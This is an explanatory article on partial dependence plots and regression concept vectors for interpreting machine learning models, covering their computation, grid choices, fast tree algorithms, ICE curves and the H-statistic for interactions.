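# Partial dependence plots and regression concept vectors: how they explain machine learning models and where they fail

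## Models, features, layers and concepts

Partial dependence plots and regression concept vectors are two methods for explaining how a trained machine learning model responds to its inputs. A partial dependence plot (PDP) is a graph of the model's average prediction as one input, such as a patient's age, varies. A regression concept vector (RCV) is a direction in a neural network's internal numbers along which a measurable property, such as the size of the cells in an image, increases. The slope of the network's output along that direction indicates how the network responds to the property. Friedman (1999) described the PDP in *Greedy Function Approximation* as a tool for interpreting models made of many decision trees, and the *Annals of Statistics* published the final version as Friedman (2001). Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018) proposed the RCV in *Regression Concept Vectors for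 Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology* for a network that sorts microscope images of breast tissue into tumour and non-tumour.

### Models that people can read and models that they cannot

A trained model is a function f that takes a list of inputs x and returns a prediction f(x). *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (Wright, Burk and colleagues, 2024) uses a table of 270 patients, with one row per patient and 13 columns for inputs such as age, type of chest pain and the result of a stress test. Each of these columns is a feature. Another column, the target, records whether the patient has heart disease. A learning algorithm searches for a function whose predictions come close to the recorded targets. Both explanation methods are applied to f after training and do not change it.

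In linear regression, f is a weighted sum, f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ, and the algorithm picks the weights that minimize the average squared difference between prediction and target. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) use Portuguese school grades, which run from 0 to 20, to predict a pupil's mathematics grade from the grade in Portuguese. They get 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55), where 12.55 is the average Portuguese grade. A pupil with that average grade has a predicted mathematics grade of 10.46, and each further point in Portuguese adds 0.77 to the prediction. But a linear model with hundreds of features and complex interaction terms is not very interpretable, as Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) point out in *Interpretable Machine Learning*.

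Freiesleben and colleagues then train a small neural network on the same school data, this time with all the recorded attributes. Its formula is

f(x) = σ₃(W₃σ₂(W₂σ₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃),

where each W is a table of weights, each b a list of constants and each σ a simple nonlinear function. The mean squared error on pupils outside the training data falls from 16.0 to 8.9. (The race is not quite fair, since the linear model had one feature to work with.) But nobody can look at one weight and tell what a feature does. A large entry in W₁ may raise the prediction, lower it or make no difference, depending on all the other weights.

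Boosted tree ensembles are also hard to interpret, because they add up the predictions of many decision trees. A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about the features, with a prediction at the end of each branch. In gradient boosting, a common variant, each new tree fits the errors left by the earlier ones. One small tree is easy to follow, but in a sum of several hundred, a feature such as age may appear in most of the trees, at different cut-offs and beneath different earlier questions, so no single number gives its effect.

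Trees with only one question each are an exception, because their sum can be written as a separate curve for each feature. That restriction can reduce accuracy. Friedman predicted the titanium content of 13,317 garnets from their other chemical concentrations and the geological setting. The error on the test garnets was 0.58 times that of the best constant guess with one question per tree, and 0.48 times with two. Friedman interpreted the difference as a sign of interactions, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another.

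Researchers call a model a black box when its parameters give no direct reading of this kind. The term is a little loose, because anyone with the file can print every weight of a neural network, but the weights mean nothing individually. One way to explain such a model is to change its inputs and observe the predictions, which works for any model. Friedman recommended the PDP on these grounds in 2001 for neural networks, nearest-neighbour methods and "any 'black box' prediction method". Another way is to look inside the model for structures larger than single weights, as analysts do when they use RCVs with neural networks.

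### One prediction or many, the model or the world

A local explanation concerns one prediction, while a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, give both kinds for a model of coronary artery disease, using a table with 1,189 rows and 11 features. They use a method called SHAP to split the prediction for Patient 22 into one contribution per feature. The patient's type of chest pain lowered the predicted risk by 0.15, and the slope of one segment of the electrocardiogram raised it by 0.14. This may be what a doctor treating Patient 22 wants, but it is a poor guide to how the model uses chest pain in general, because the same symptom can affect the prediction differently for another patient. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*,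 warn that local explanations of two inputs from the same class can contradict each other.

A PDP is global because it averages over all the rows. The RCV method first computes a local slope for each image, then combines the slopes into a global score.

Explaining a model also differs from explaining the world the data came from. Freiesleben and colleagues call these two aims model audit and scientific inference, and they argue that much of the research on interpretation mixes them up. Padmanabhan and colleagues recall two medical cases that show the difference. In one, a neural network for detecting pneumonia relied on hospital-specific marks on the chest X-rays. An auditor needs to find this, though it has nothing to do with pneumonia. In the other, a risk model learned that patients with asthma had fewer complications. An explanation in which asthma lowers the predicted risk would have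 been right about the model. But the patients did well because hospitals treated them aggressively, so a doctor who took the explanation as a fact about asthma might have withheld the care that kept their risk low.

### From pixels to directions

The columns of a patient table have names that doctors use, but the inputs of an image network do not. Graziani and colleagues' network takes a patch of tissue 224 pixels wide and 224 pixels high, with three colour values for each pixel, so x has 150,528 entries. Each entry is technically a feature, and one could draw a PDP for the red value of the pixel in row 40, column 112. The plot would be nearly useless, because a nucleus can lie anywhere in the patch and no fixed pixel represents it. Li makes the same complaint in *Detecting Concepts* about explanations that assign importance to single pixels. Heat maps, which colour the pixels that most affect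 a prediction, help somewhat, but each covers only one picture, and a person still has to work out what the coloured region contains.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) lists some of the terms pathologists use to describe tissue, including necrosis (dead tissue) and mitotic figures (dividing cells). In this literature, a concept is a human-defined property like these. The network has no input for a concept, so the analyst has to supply examples that someone has labeled or measured.

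Researchers look for concepts in the computation between a neural network's input and its output. The network computes in steps called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, forms weighted sums, usually applies a nonlinear function and passes on a new list. The numbers in the new list are the layer's activations for the given input. A layer's m activations are the coordinates of a point in an m-dimensional space, which Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, calls the layer's latent space. Each image corresponds to one point in this space, and two images that produce similar activations lie close together even if they differ in almost every pixel.

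A single activation often does not correspond to a single concept. Freiesleben and colleagues show one unit of an image network that responds to cat heads, car bodies and bees. A direction in activation space combines many activations in fixed proportions, so it may follow a property that no single unit follows. Researchers have to check whether it does for each concept and each layer.

The gradient extends the idea of slope to functions of many variables. It has one entry per activation, which gives the rate at which the network's output changes when that activation rises a little and the others stay fixed. Multiplying the gradient and a direction entry by entry and adding the products gives the slope along that direction. Suppose a layer has two activations, the gradient at some image is (0.3, −0.1), and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The slope is 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.8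 = 0.10, so a small step of 0.05 along the direction raises the output by about 0.005. The gradient, and therefore the slope, will usually be different at another image. Even at the same image, the slope is only a reliable guide to small changes in the activations.

### Measuring a concept

Some concepts, such as stripes in a picture, are either present or absent. Kim and colleagues designed their method, the forerunner of the RCV, for yes-or-no labels of this kind. The size of a cell nucleus varies continuously, with no natural cut-off, but it still matters because pathologists who grade breast cancer by the Nottingham system assign higher grades to larger nuclei.

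Graziani and colleagues therefore use a concept measure, a number that records how much of the property each example has. For nucleus area, they take patches in which annotators have already outlined every nucleus and compute the mean area inside the outlines for each patch. They did this, and similar calculations for shape and texture, on 300 patches of breast tissue. The measure is computed from the outlines, independently of the network. The choice of measure is debatable. If one nucleus among forty is three times the normal size, the mean area rises by only 5 per cent, though a pathologist might well notice that nucleus first.

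Linear regression now comes back in a second role, as a tool instead of a model to explain. The inputs are the activations that each patch produces, the target is the patch's mean nucleus area, and the fitted weights supply the direction. R² expresses how good the fit is:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean).

R² equals 1 if the regression predicts the area exactly for every patch and 0 if it does no better than guessing the average area each time. An R² of 0.7 means the regression accounts for 70 per cent of the variation in the measure.

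A regression can have a high R² on the data used to fit it and still predict new data poorly. Extra inputs never lower R² on the fitting data, even when they are pure noise, and a least-squares regression with thousands of activations and 300 patches can usually fit any list of 300 numbers perfectly, even random ones. Wright and colleagues describe the same danger with decision trees, where a tree that grows until each branch ends in a single patient predicts the training data perfectly but may fail on the next patient. Measuring R² on held-out data, meaning examples not used in the fit, avoids this problem. R² on held-out data is negative when the predictions are worse than simply predicting the average.

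Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two variables follow a straight line, rising or falling. Graziani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between the contrast of the nuclei, one of their texture measures, and the network's tumour probability. In a regression with one input, R² is the square of the correlation, so contrast alone accounts linearly for about 17 per cent of the variation in the output. Correlation between inputs causes problems when a calculation changes one input and leaves the other alone. In an example from the textbook chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, tall people tend to weigh more, so changing height but not weight soon produces combinations of height and weight that no real person has.

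### What each method needs and returns

A PDP shows how a model's average prediction changes as one feature takes different values. Drawing one requires rows of data and a way to obtain predictions, but no access to the model's internals, and the result is a curve in the units of the prediction. An analyst computes an RCV to find out whether a network's output rises or falls, and how steeply, as the activations move towards higher values of a concept measure. This requires the activations of a chosen layer, the gradient of the output with respect to them, and a set of measured examples. The result is a direction and a score that combines the slopes for many inputs into one number. A standard boosted tree ensemble has no layers and no useful gradient, so an analyst can use a PDP on it but not an RCV. Nobody can draw a PDP of nucleus area for Graziani and colleagues' network, because nucleus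 area is not among its 150,528 inputs.

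## How a partial dependence plot is computed

A graph can show a function of one or two variables, but not a heart disease model with thirteen inputs. If an analyst fixes twelve of the inputs, the model becomes a function of the remaining one, but its graph depends on the twelve values the analyst picked. In *Greedy Function Approximation*, Friedman solved this by averaging the model's output over the values those twelve inputs take in the data.

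### Definition and algorithm

Call the plotted feature S and all the other features C. (S can also be a small group of features.) The partial dependence of a model f at the value x_S is

PD(x_S) = E[f(x_S, X_C)] = ∫ f(x_S, x_C) p(x_C) dx_C.

E is the average over the other features, and p(x_C) is their marginal distribution, meaning their distribution over all the data. The formula pairs age 30 and age 75 with the same set of blood pressures, even though older patients tend to have higher blood pressure, so it can produce patients unlike anyone in the data.

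Nobody knows the true distribution, so in practice the average runs over the n rows of a dataset:

PD(x_S) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ f(x_S, x_C⁽ⁱ⁾),

where x_C⁽ⁱ⁾ stands for the other features in row i. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Choose a grid of K values for the plotted feature.
2. Copy the data and overwrite the feature's column with the first grid value, in every row.
3. Run the model on the altered copy, which gives n predictions.
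4. Average the predictions. The result is one point of the curve.
5. Repeat with each of the other grid values and join the points.

The recorded targets play no part in this, so a model that predicts badly has a PDP that looks as tidy as any other.

Take the model f = 2x₁ + x₁x₂ and a dataset of four rows in which x₂ is 1, 2, 3 and 6. The table shows the predictions after overwriting x₁ in every row with 0, 1 and 2 in turn.

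| x₂ in the row | x₁ set to 0 | x₁ set to 1 | x₁ set to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 6 | 0 | 8 | 16 |
| **Average** | **0** | **5** | **10** |

The PDP is the straight line 5x₁. Algebra gives the same answer, because x₂ averages 3, so 2x₁ + x₁x₂ averages (2 + 3)x₁. Each of the four rows also has its own line, called an ICE curve, and their slopes are 3, 4, 5 and 8.

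The line depends on the rows' x₂ values but not on their original x₁ values, which step 2 erases. If the last row had an x₂ of 2 instead of 6, the average would be 2 and the PDP would be 4x₁, even though the model is the same. A PDP therefore depends on the dataset as well as the model, so two hospitals that plot the same model on their own patients can get different curves.

### When the curve recovers the model's own term

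Suppose the plotted feature enters the model only through a term of its own, so that f(x) = g(x_S) + h(x_C). After the overwriting, every row has the same x_S, so the average of g(x_S) is just g(x_S). The average of h is some constant c. Hence

PD(x_S) = g(x_S) + c,

and the curve has exactly the shape of g, shifted up or down. If the model is a product instead, f(x) = g(x_S) · h(x_C), the same reasoning gives PD(x_S) = c · g(x_S). The worked example is a product, since 2x₁ + x₁x₂ = x₁(2 + x₂), and its c is 5.

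Neither derivation requires the features to be independent of each other, which was Friedman's argument for averaging over the marginal distribution. Averaging the predictions for only the rows that have the value x_S would also include the effects of other features correlated with x_S. For example, if a model used only weight, its average prediction would differ between tall and short people, while its partial dependence on height would correctly be flat.

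In the multiplicative case, the curve is upside down if the average of h is negative and flat if the average is zero. If x₂ had averaged −2 in the worked example, the PDP of x₁ would have been flat, even though x₁ changes the prediction in every row where x₂ is not −2.

Most models are neither sums nor products, but a group of features may still separate from the rest. Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, use a standard test function with this structure:

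f(x) = 10 sin(πx₀x₁) + 20(x₂ − 0.5)² + 10x₃ + 5x₄,

where each feature is uniform between 0 and 1. The joint partial dependence on x₀ and x₁ is 10 sin(πx₀x₁) + 9.17, so a surface plot of the pair shows their term exactly. A plot of x₀ alone shows the sine averaged over x₁. At x₀ = 1 the average of the sine term is 6.37, but the term itself is 10 for a row with x₁ = 0.5 and 0 for a row with x₁ = 1. Friedman accordingly advised plotting features together when they interact in complicated ways.

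To check whether a grouping works, Friedman also proposed adding or multiplying the partial dependence on the chosen features and the partial dependence on all the others, then correlating the result with the model's predictions over the training data. In the worked example, the partial dependence on x₂ is (2 + x₂) times the average of x₁. Multiplying this by 5x₁, the partial dependence on x₁, gives a constant times f, so the correlation is perfect and the product form is right. A low correlation for both the sum and the product suggests that the plots leave out much of the model.

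### Titanium in garnets

For the main demonstration, Friedman used a boosted tree ensemble to predict titanium content from eleven features of the 13,317 garnets in the previous section. Gallium and zirconium ranked well ahead of the other features on a measure of influence on the ensemble, and manganese oxide ranked third. Friedman plotted the partial dependence on these three features, individually and in pairs.

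The one-feature plots have different vertical scales. The axis for predicted titanium runs from 1 to 5 in the gallium plot and from 1.8 to 3.0 in the manganese oxide plot, so curves that look equally steep can represent effects of very different sizes.

The surface for gallium and zirconium shows an interaction that the separate curves could not. When either element is at its lowest values, the prediction hardly depends on the other, and as one increases, the effect of the other grows. The surface's vertical axis extends to 10, twice as far as in the gallium plot. The highest predictions occur where both elements are abundant, and a one-feature curve averages them with predictions for the many garnets in which the other element is scarce. Manganese oxide and zirconium also interact, but less strongly.

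In the same paper, Friedman also predicted income from 13 other answers in 9,409 questionnaires filled in by shopping mall customers in the San Francisco Bay Area. Using trees with more than one split barely improved accuracy, which suggests that interactions hardly matter here. Friedman therefore plotted a purely additive model, which the one-feature curves describe completely, so they can be read without the surfaces that the garnet curves needed. Predicted income peaks at ages 45 to 54 and then declines.

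### Choosing the grid

The simplest grid contains every value of the feature that occurs in the data. The appendix of *Model Transparency and Interpretability* (2022), a survey with applications to insurance, uses this version. If all n rows have different values, it takes n² predictions. That is manageable for 270 patients (72,900 predictions), but a million rows would require a trillion.

Using an evenly spaced grid reduces computation. By default, the *partial_dependence* function in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, places 100 equally spaced points between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the feature. If the feature has fewer than 100 distinct values, the function uses those instead. Cutting off the tails keeps a few extreme values from stretching the axis, but about a tenth of the rows fall outside the plotted range. Since version 1.7, scikit-learn has also let analysts supply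 their own grid values.

The alternative is a grid of quantiles, which has more points where there are more data. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) suggests that deciles are enough for a quick approximation. Quantiles suit features like the garnet concentrations, many of which have a long tail of large values. Most points on an even grid from the smallest value to the largest would fall in a range that contains only a few unusual rocks.

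Any of these coarser grids can miss a narrow effect. *WOODELF++* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a television ratings model with a spike in viewers between 11:30 and 13:00. A grid with points at 6:00, 10:00, 14:00 and 18:00 misses the spike. Another hypothetical model predicts a higher risk of fraud for users who leave their salary at the default value of 60,000. Even a grid of a thousand points might not include that value.

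For tree ensembles, Wettenstein and colleagues build the grid from the thresholds at which the trees split on the feature. A tree's prediction changes only when the feature crosses one of these thresholds, so the PDP is flat between neighbouring thresholds and the grid reproduces the whole curve. For the transaction amount in a fraud dataset, 66 thresholds gave the exact curve, while 100 evenly spaced points missed some of its jumps. Smooth models such as most neural networks have no thresholds, so an analyst who suspects a narrow effect can only use a finer grid.

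### Centring and the vertical scale

The height of a PDP mostly reflects the average prediction rather than the plotted feature, so analysts often subtract a constant. Friedman subtracted each income curve's mean over the data, while Wettenstein and colleagues subtract the mean prediction. The two constants are equal for an additive model. In the worked example they differ by the covariance of x₁ and x₂, so the choice affects the curve's height when features interact and are correlated, but never its shape.

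For a classifier, the analyst must also choose whether to average probabilities or log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and the choice affects the shape of the curve. Suppose the log-odds are x₁ + x₂, and half the rows have x₂ = −4 and half have x₂ = 0. When x₁ goes from 0 to 2, the average log-odds go from −2 to 0, which convert to probabilities of 0.12 and 0.50. The average probability goes from 0.26 to 0.50. Because the model is additive in log-odds but not in probabilities, the log-odds PDP recovers its x₁ term exactly, up to a constant, while the probability PDP does not. A doctor will probably still want probabilities, since they are easier to act on, but a bend in a probability curve may come from the conversion rather than from anything the model has learned about the feature.

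Users can easily make this choice by accident. By default, scikit-learn uses a fast method for boosted trees that always returns the model's raw score, while the same function returns probabilities for many other classifiers. Someone who compares two models carelessly can therefore end up with one curve in log-odds and the other in probabilities. In two of the library's boosting classes, the fast method also leaves out the starting value of the boosting process. This usually only shifts the curve by a constant, but the curve is wrong if the user has chosen a starting model whose predictions vary from row to row.

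With more than two classes, the textbook chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* recommends a separate line or plot for each class.

### Categories and pairs of features

A categorical feature needs no grid. The analyst sets every row to one category, averages the predictions and repeats this for each category. The averages are drawn as bars because a line would suggest an order that the categories do not have. Friedman did this for occupation, marital status and type of home in the income data.

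For two features, the grid consists of all pairs of values, and the result is a surface, or a heat map if both features are categorical. *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*, in the scikit-learn user guide, gives an example in which predicted bicycle rentals depend mainly on humidity above 20 degrees Celsius, and on both temperature and humidity below that.

Subtracting the average prediction and the two individual effects from the joint partial dependence gives the interaction between two features. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the average prediction is 5. Fixing one feature raises it to 10, and fixing another lowers it to 3. If the two effects just added up, fixing both would give 5 + 5 − 2 = 8. The joint partial dependence is 12, so the interaction contributes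 4 at that point. Similar sums with more terms give the interactions among three or more features.

### What it costs

A curve with K grid points takes K · n predictions, and a surface with K values per feature takes K² · n. A 10-point curve for the 270 heart patients takes 2,700 predictions, which a laptop can make quickly. The fraud dataset that Wettenstein and colleagues use has 472,432 rows and 397 features. A 100-point curve for every feature would take about 19 billion predictions, and a surface for each of the 78,606 feature pairs, with five values per feature, would take more than 900 billion.

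The predictions do not depend on each other, so a computer with many processors can compute them in parallel. Averaging over a random sample of rows also saves time, but it adds some sampling error. Liu and colleagues suggest computing the curve with 100 rows and again with 200, and accepting the result if the two curves nearly coincide. Both methods work for any model, but decision trees allow much larger speedups.

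### Friedman's shortcut for trees

Friedman's method for trees makes one pass through each tree for every grid value, without going back to the data rows. It starts at the root with a weight of 1. At a split on the plotted feature, it follows the branch that matches the grid value and keeps the weight unchanged. At any other split, it follows both branches and multiplies the weight of each by the share of training rows that went that way. The partial dependence is the weighted average of the predictions at the leaves it reaches. For an ensemble, the method combines the trees' results in the same way as the ensemble combines their predictions.

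This is very fast, but the answer can differ from the average over rows. Liu and colleagues show this with 2,500 rows and a tree that sorts them into four groups, by whether x₁ and x₂ are low or high:

| | x₂ low | x₂ high |
|---|---|---|
| **x₁ low** | predicts 10 (500 rows) | predicts −5 (250 rows) |
| **x₁ high** | predicts −5 (250 rows) | predicts 10 (1,500 rows) |

By definition, the partial dependence at a low x₁ is the model's average prediction when x₁ is set to low in all 2,500 rows. The model then predicts 10 for the 750 rows with a low x₂ and −5 for the other 1,750, so the average is −0.5.

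Now suppose the tree splits on x₁ first. Friedman's method follows the "low" branch to a split on x₂. Of the 750 training rows that reached this split, 500 went to the prediction of 10 and 250 to −5, so the method returns 5. A tree that splits on x₂ first makes identical predictions for every input, but the method divides the weight at its root in the proportion 750 to 1,750 and returns −0.5, the correct value. The method therefore gives the same function two partial dependences with opposite signs, depending on the order of the splits.

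This happens because the features are correlated. Two thirds of the rows with a low x₁ also have a low x₂, compared with only 30 per cent of all rows. Below a split on x₁, the training shares therefore reflect the distribution of x₂ conditional on x₁, which Friedman's definition was meant to avoid. More data does not help, because the shares converge to the wrong values.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. According to the scikit-learn user guide, the two methods should generally give similar results, and the library uses the shortcut by default for the tree models that support it. Liu and colleagues compared the methods on 96 public datasets and found that the importance of at least one leading component of the model differed by more than 30 per cent in 33 of them. Averaging over a sample of just 100 rows produced gaps that large in only 9. Their components include interactions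 as well as single-feature effects, so this result does not mean that a third of all PDPs are badly wrong, but it suggests that large discrepancies are not rare.

In one example, a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The exact calculation gives a small positive interaction between prime working age and being a husband, but a value around zero or slightly negative for wives. Friedman's shortcut gives zero for both, which could mislead someone into concluding that age affects the two groups alike.

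### Exact and fast

Liu and colleagues' own algorithm, FastPD, returns the row average exactly and still avoids most of the work. It relies on the fact that each end point of a tree, or leaf, covers a box in the space of features. The partial dependence is a sum over the leaves:

PD(x_S) = Σⱼ cⱼ · [x_S lies within leaf j's limits] · (share of rows whose other features lie within leaf j's limits).

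Here cⱼ is the prediction at leaf j, and the square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The share of rows does not depend on the exact grid value, so FastPD counts the rows once, stores the counts at the leaves and looks them up for every grid value. In the example above, the leaf for low x₁ and low x₂ would store the share of all rows with a low x₂, 750 out of 2,500, whichever variable the tree splits on first.

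The work now grows with the number of rows plus the number of evaluation points, instead of their product. Liu and colleagues timed computing every one-feature and joint partial dependence for a model with seven features, 20 trees and 8,000 rows, evaluated at all 8,000 rows. The direct method took 13,722 seconds, nearly four hours, and FastPD took 1.26 seconds. Some of that gap probably comes from the programming, since the direct method was a simple Python script and FastPD used compiled code. The growth in running time is better evidence, because going from 1,000 rows to 8,000 made the direct method 63 times slower, close to the 64 expected if time grows with the square of the number of rows.

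WOODELF++, by Wettenstein and colleagues, goes further by handling each path from the root to a leaf separately. It turns each path into a logical condition on which features take the grid value and which keep the row's own value. It puts the grid values of all the features into one small table, so a single run produces every curve. Wettenstein and colleagues tested it on the fraud data with an ensemble of 100 trees, each up to six questions deep. The times below are for ordinary processors.

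| Task | Row average in scikit-learn | FastPD | WOODELF++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curves for all features, 10 points each | 112 minutes | 99 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Curves for all features, 100 points each | 19 hours (estimate) | 99 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Surfaces for all pairs, 5 values per feature | 35 days (estimate) | 130 seconds | 19 seconds |

The 35-day figure is extrapolated from ten pairs of features, and the paper's headline speed-up of five orders of magnitude depends on it. The measured times also show a large speed-up. On a dataset of 4.9 million network connections, computing ten-point curves took 100 minutes with scikit-learn, 519 seconds with FastPD and 96 seconds with WOODELF++. The results agreed with scikit-learn's to within 0.00001 on a test with 1,000 rows.

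WOODELF++ offers little benefit on small datasets. With 353 diabetes patients and five grid points, it took 0.39 seconds, while scikit-learn took 0.25. Its running time also roughly doubles with each extra level of tree depth, and on the fraud data it rose from 11 seconds at depth six to 142 seconds at depth ten.

Wettenstein and colleagues report a far larger advantage for computing the interactions among every possible set of features. They estimate that FastPD would take millions of years on the fraud data, while WOODELF++ took under five minutes. Few analysts will need this, and Liu and colleagues expect high-order interactions to contribute little in practice. For ordinary plots, it is more useful to compare WOODELF++ with Friedman's shortcut. The shortcut took 3.3 seconds to compute five-point curves for all the features in the fraud data, and WOODELF++ took 14.5 seconds to compute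 the exact curves. The exact method takes only about 11 seconds longer, and its result does not depend on the order of a tree's splits, so the original reason for the approximation has largely disappeared.

### Training a network to have a given curve

All of this takes the trained model as given. Claes and colleagues turn the procedure around and use partial dependence during training, so that a neural network's average response to a feature follows a shape that experts already know. Engineers expect the strength of concrete to grow with the logarithm of its age, for instance. The training then minimizes

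(1 − λ) · (prediction error) + λ · (gap between the network's PD and the expected curve),

where both parts are mean squared differences and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The expert has to supply only the form of the curve, such as a · ln(age) + b. The procedure first fits a and b to the raw targets. It then alternates between adjusting the network and adjusting a and b to the network's current partial dependence.

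The location of the grid points mattered a great deal. Claes and colleagues compared points at the feature values in the training data with points spread evenly over a range that can extend beyond those values. For the concrete, they trained networks on at most 100 samples no more than 15 days old and tested them on 706 older ones. Unconstrained networks predicted these poorly. Constraints at the observed ages helped little, and with fewer samples they increased the errors. Constraints at evenly spaced points brought the errors close to those of networks trained on concrete of all ages. The same happened with the acidity of lakes and rivers, where the networks were trained on water of low alkalinity and tested on water of high alkalinity.

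The constraint also reduces the amount of data a network needs. On an artificial problem with two correlated features whose effects multiply, constrained networks with 50 training rows predicted about as well as unconstrained ones with 300. Using evenly spaced points improved the predictions further. For concrete of all ages, the advantage disappeared once there were 100 training samples, presumably because the logarithm was by then clear enough from the data. The method still worked when the expected curves were somewhat wrong, as long as they were reasonably close to the truth.

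Training takes longer because each point on the curve requires predictions for all the rows, although using a random subset of rows would reduce the time. A more basic limitation is that the constraint applies only to the average, so a network can satisfy it even if its predictions rise too steeply for some kinds of concrete and hardly at all for others. Claes and colleagues suggest constraining the individual ICE curves as a next step. After this training, a logarithmic PDP is also no longer evidence that the data contain a logarithm, because the analyst imposed that shape on the network.

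## Interactions that the average hides

The model f = x₁x₂ has a flat PDP for x₁ when x₂ is −1 in half the rows of the dataset and +1 in the other half. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 lowers the prediction by 1 in the first half and raises it by 1 in the second, so the average stays at zero. A model that ignored x₁ would also have a flat PDP for x₁.

A PDP can mislead even when the effects cancel only partly. If x₂ were +1 in 60 per cent of the rows, the PDP would have a slope of 0.2. This slope is a fifth of the size of the effect in any row, and it has the wrong sign for 40 per cent of the rows.

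Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, show the same problem in a trained model. They generated 1,000 rows from

y = 0.2x₁ − 5x₂ + 10x₂ · [x₃ ≥ 0] + noise,

where the square bracket again stands for 1 or 0 and each feature is uniform between −1 and 1. The slope of x₂ is −5 when x₃ is negative and +5 when it is not. They then trained a boosted tree ensemble on these rows, and its PDP for x₂ came out nearly flat. Even a scatterplot of the raw data, which needs no model at all, gives a better idea of what x₂ does.

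### One curve per row

To fix this, Goldstein and colleagues skip the averaging and draw the ICE curve of every row. The partial dependence calculation already produces all the predictions these curves need. For f = x₁x₂, the ICE plot is a cross, with half the rows on the rising line and half on the falling one.

If the plotted feature does not interact with any other feature, the model has the form g(x_S) + h(x_C), and each ICE curve is g shifted up or down by that row's value of h. The ICE curves are therefore parallel exactly when there is no interaction. The PDP alone does not show whether they are parallel, because parallel and crossing curves can have the same average.

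The vertical shifts make shapes hard to compare by eye. A centred ICE plot removes them by subtracting from each curve its own value at a reference point x*, usually the lowest or highest value of the feature:

centred curve for row i = f(x_S, x_C⁽ⁱ⁾) − f(x*, x_C⁽ⁱ⁾).

If x* is the lowest value, all the curves start at zero, and their heights at the highest value give the total effect of the feature in each row. A derivative ICE plot shows the slope of each curve instead. Without interactions, the slopes at each point are all the same, so their standard deviation shows where in the feature's range an interaction occurs. For x₃ in the simulated data, the slopes differ almost only between −0.025 and 0.025, because only the sign of x₃ matters.

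Goldstein and colleagues also used data from a clinical trial in which 156 patients with depression received either cognitive therapy or the antidepressant paroxetine. An ensemble of trees called BART used the treatment and 37 other features to predict each patient's score on the Hamilton scale of depressive symptoms after 15 weeks. The PDP for treatment was flat, suggesting that the choice of treatment makes no difference. But in the centred ICE plot, switching patients from therapy to paroxetine changed their predicted scores by between −3 and +3 points, a range that matters clinically. The model generally predicted better results with therapy for married patients and with paroxetine for unmarried ones.

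With 38 features and 156 patients, a flexible model could easily find such a pattern in noise, so Goldstein and colleagues devised a visual test. They fitted a model in which treatment did not interact with any other feature, generated 19 artificial datasets from it, retrained BART on each, and mixed the 19 resulting plots with the real one. A viewer who guesses has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot. They judged that the real plot clearly stood out. The same test gave only modest evidence of an interaction involving pH in a neural network that rated 5,000 white wines.

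### What ICE plots miss

The wine example also shows two practical difficulties. A plot with 5,000 curves is unreadable, so Goldstein and colleagues drew only a random fraction of them, which may leave out a small group of rows that behave differently. Part of each curve may also describe wines that do not exist, a problem the PDP shares. For many low-alcohol wines, the predicted rating fell as pH rose and then turned upwards, but the data contained no low-alcohol wines at the pH values where the rating turned upwards. Goldstein and colleagues mark each row's actual value with a dot, which at least shows how far the rest of the curve is from a real observation.

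An ICE plot also does not show which feature makes the curves differ. Colouring the curves by a second feature can reveal it, as marital status did in the depression data, but the analyst has to guess which feature to try. This is tedious with 37 candidate features, and if three features act together, no single colouring will separate the curves cleanly.

### The H-statistic

The H-statistic gives the strength of an interaction as a number, so an analyst can scan many pairs of features without looking at a plot for each. Friedman and Popescu (2008) introduced it in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*. It compares the joint partial dependence of two features with the sum of their separate ones:

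H² = Σᵢ (PD₁₂ − PD₁ − PD₂)² / Σᵢ (PD₁₂)².

The sums run over the rows. All three partial dependences are evaluated at each row's feature values and centred to average zero over the data. If the two features do not interact, PD₁₂ equals PD₁ + PD₂ and H is 0.

In the opening example, suppose that x₁ also averages zero and is independent of x₂. Then PD₁ is x₁ times the average of x₂, so it is zero everywhere, and PD₂ is zero for the same reason. The joint partial dependence is x₁x₂, so the numerator and denominator are both the sum of (x₁x₂)², and H equals 1. The flat PDP and the H of 1 together show that x₁ matters only through its interaction with x₂.

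However, H measures the interaction's share of the joint effect, not its size. The model f = 0.001x₁x₂ also has an H of 1. If the model is ax₁ + x₁x₂, the numerator stays the same but the denominator grows, so H² = 1/(1 + a²). With a = 3, H² drops to 0.1, though the interaction has not changed. Friedman and Popescu were aware of this and suggested dividing by the variation in the whole model's predictions to find influential interactions.

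Because H depends on main effects, the parts of the prediction that each feature contributes alone, it can rank interactions wrongly. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, simulated data in which x₂ interacted equally with x₁ and x₃. When they reduced the main effect of x₁, its H with x₂ rose. In another variant with small main effects, H averaged close to 1 for both pairs, even though one interaction was twice as strong as the other.

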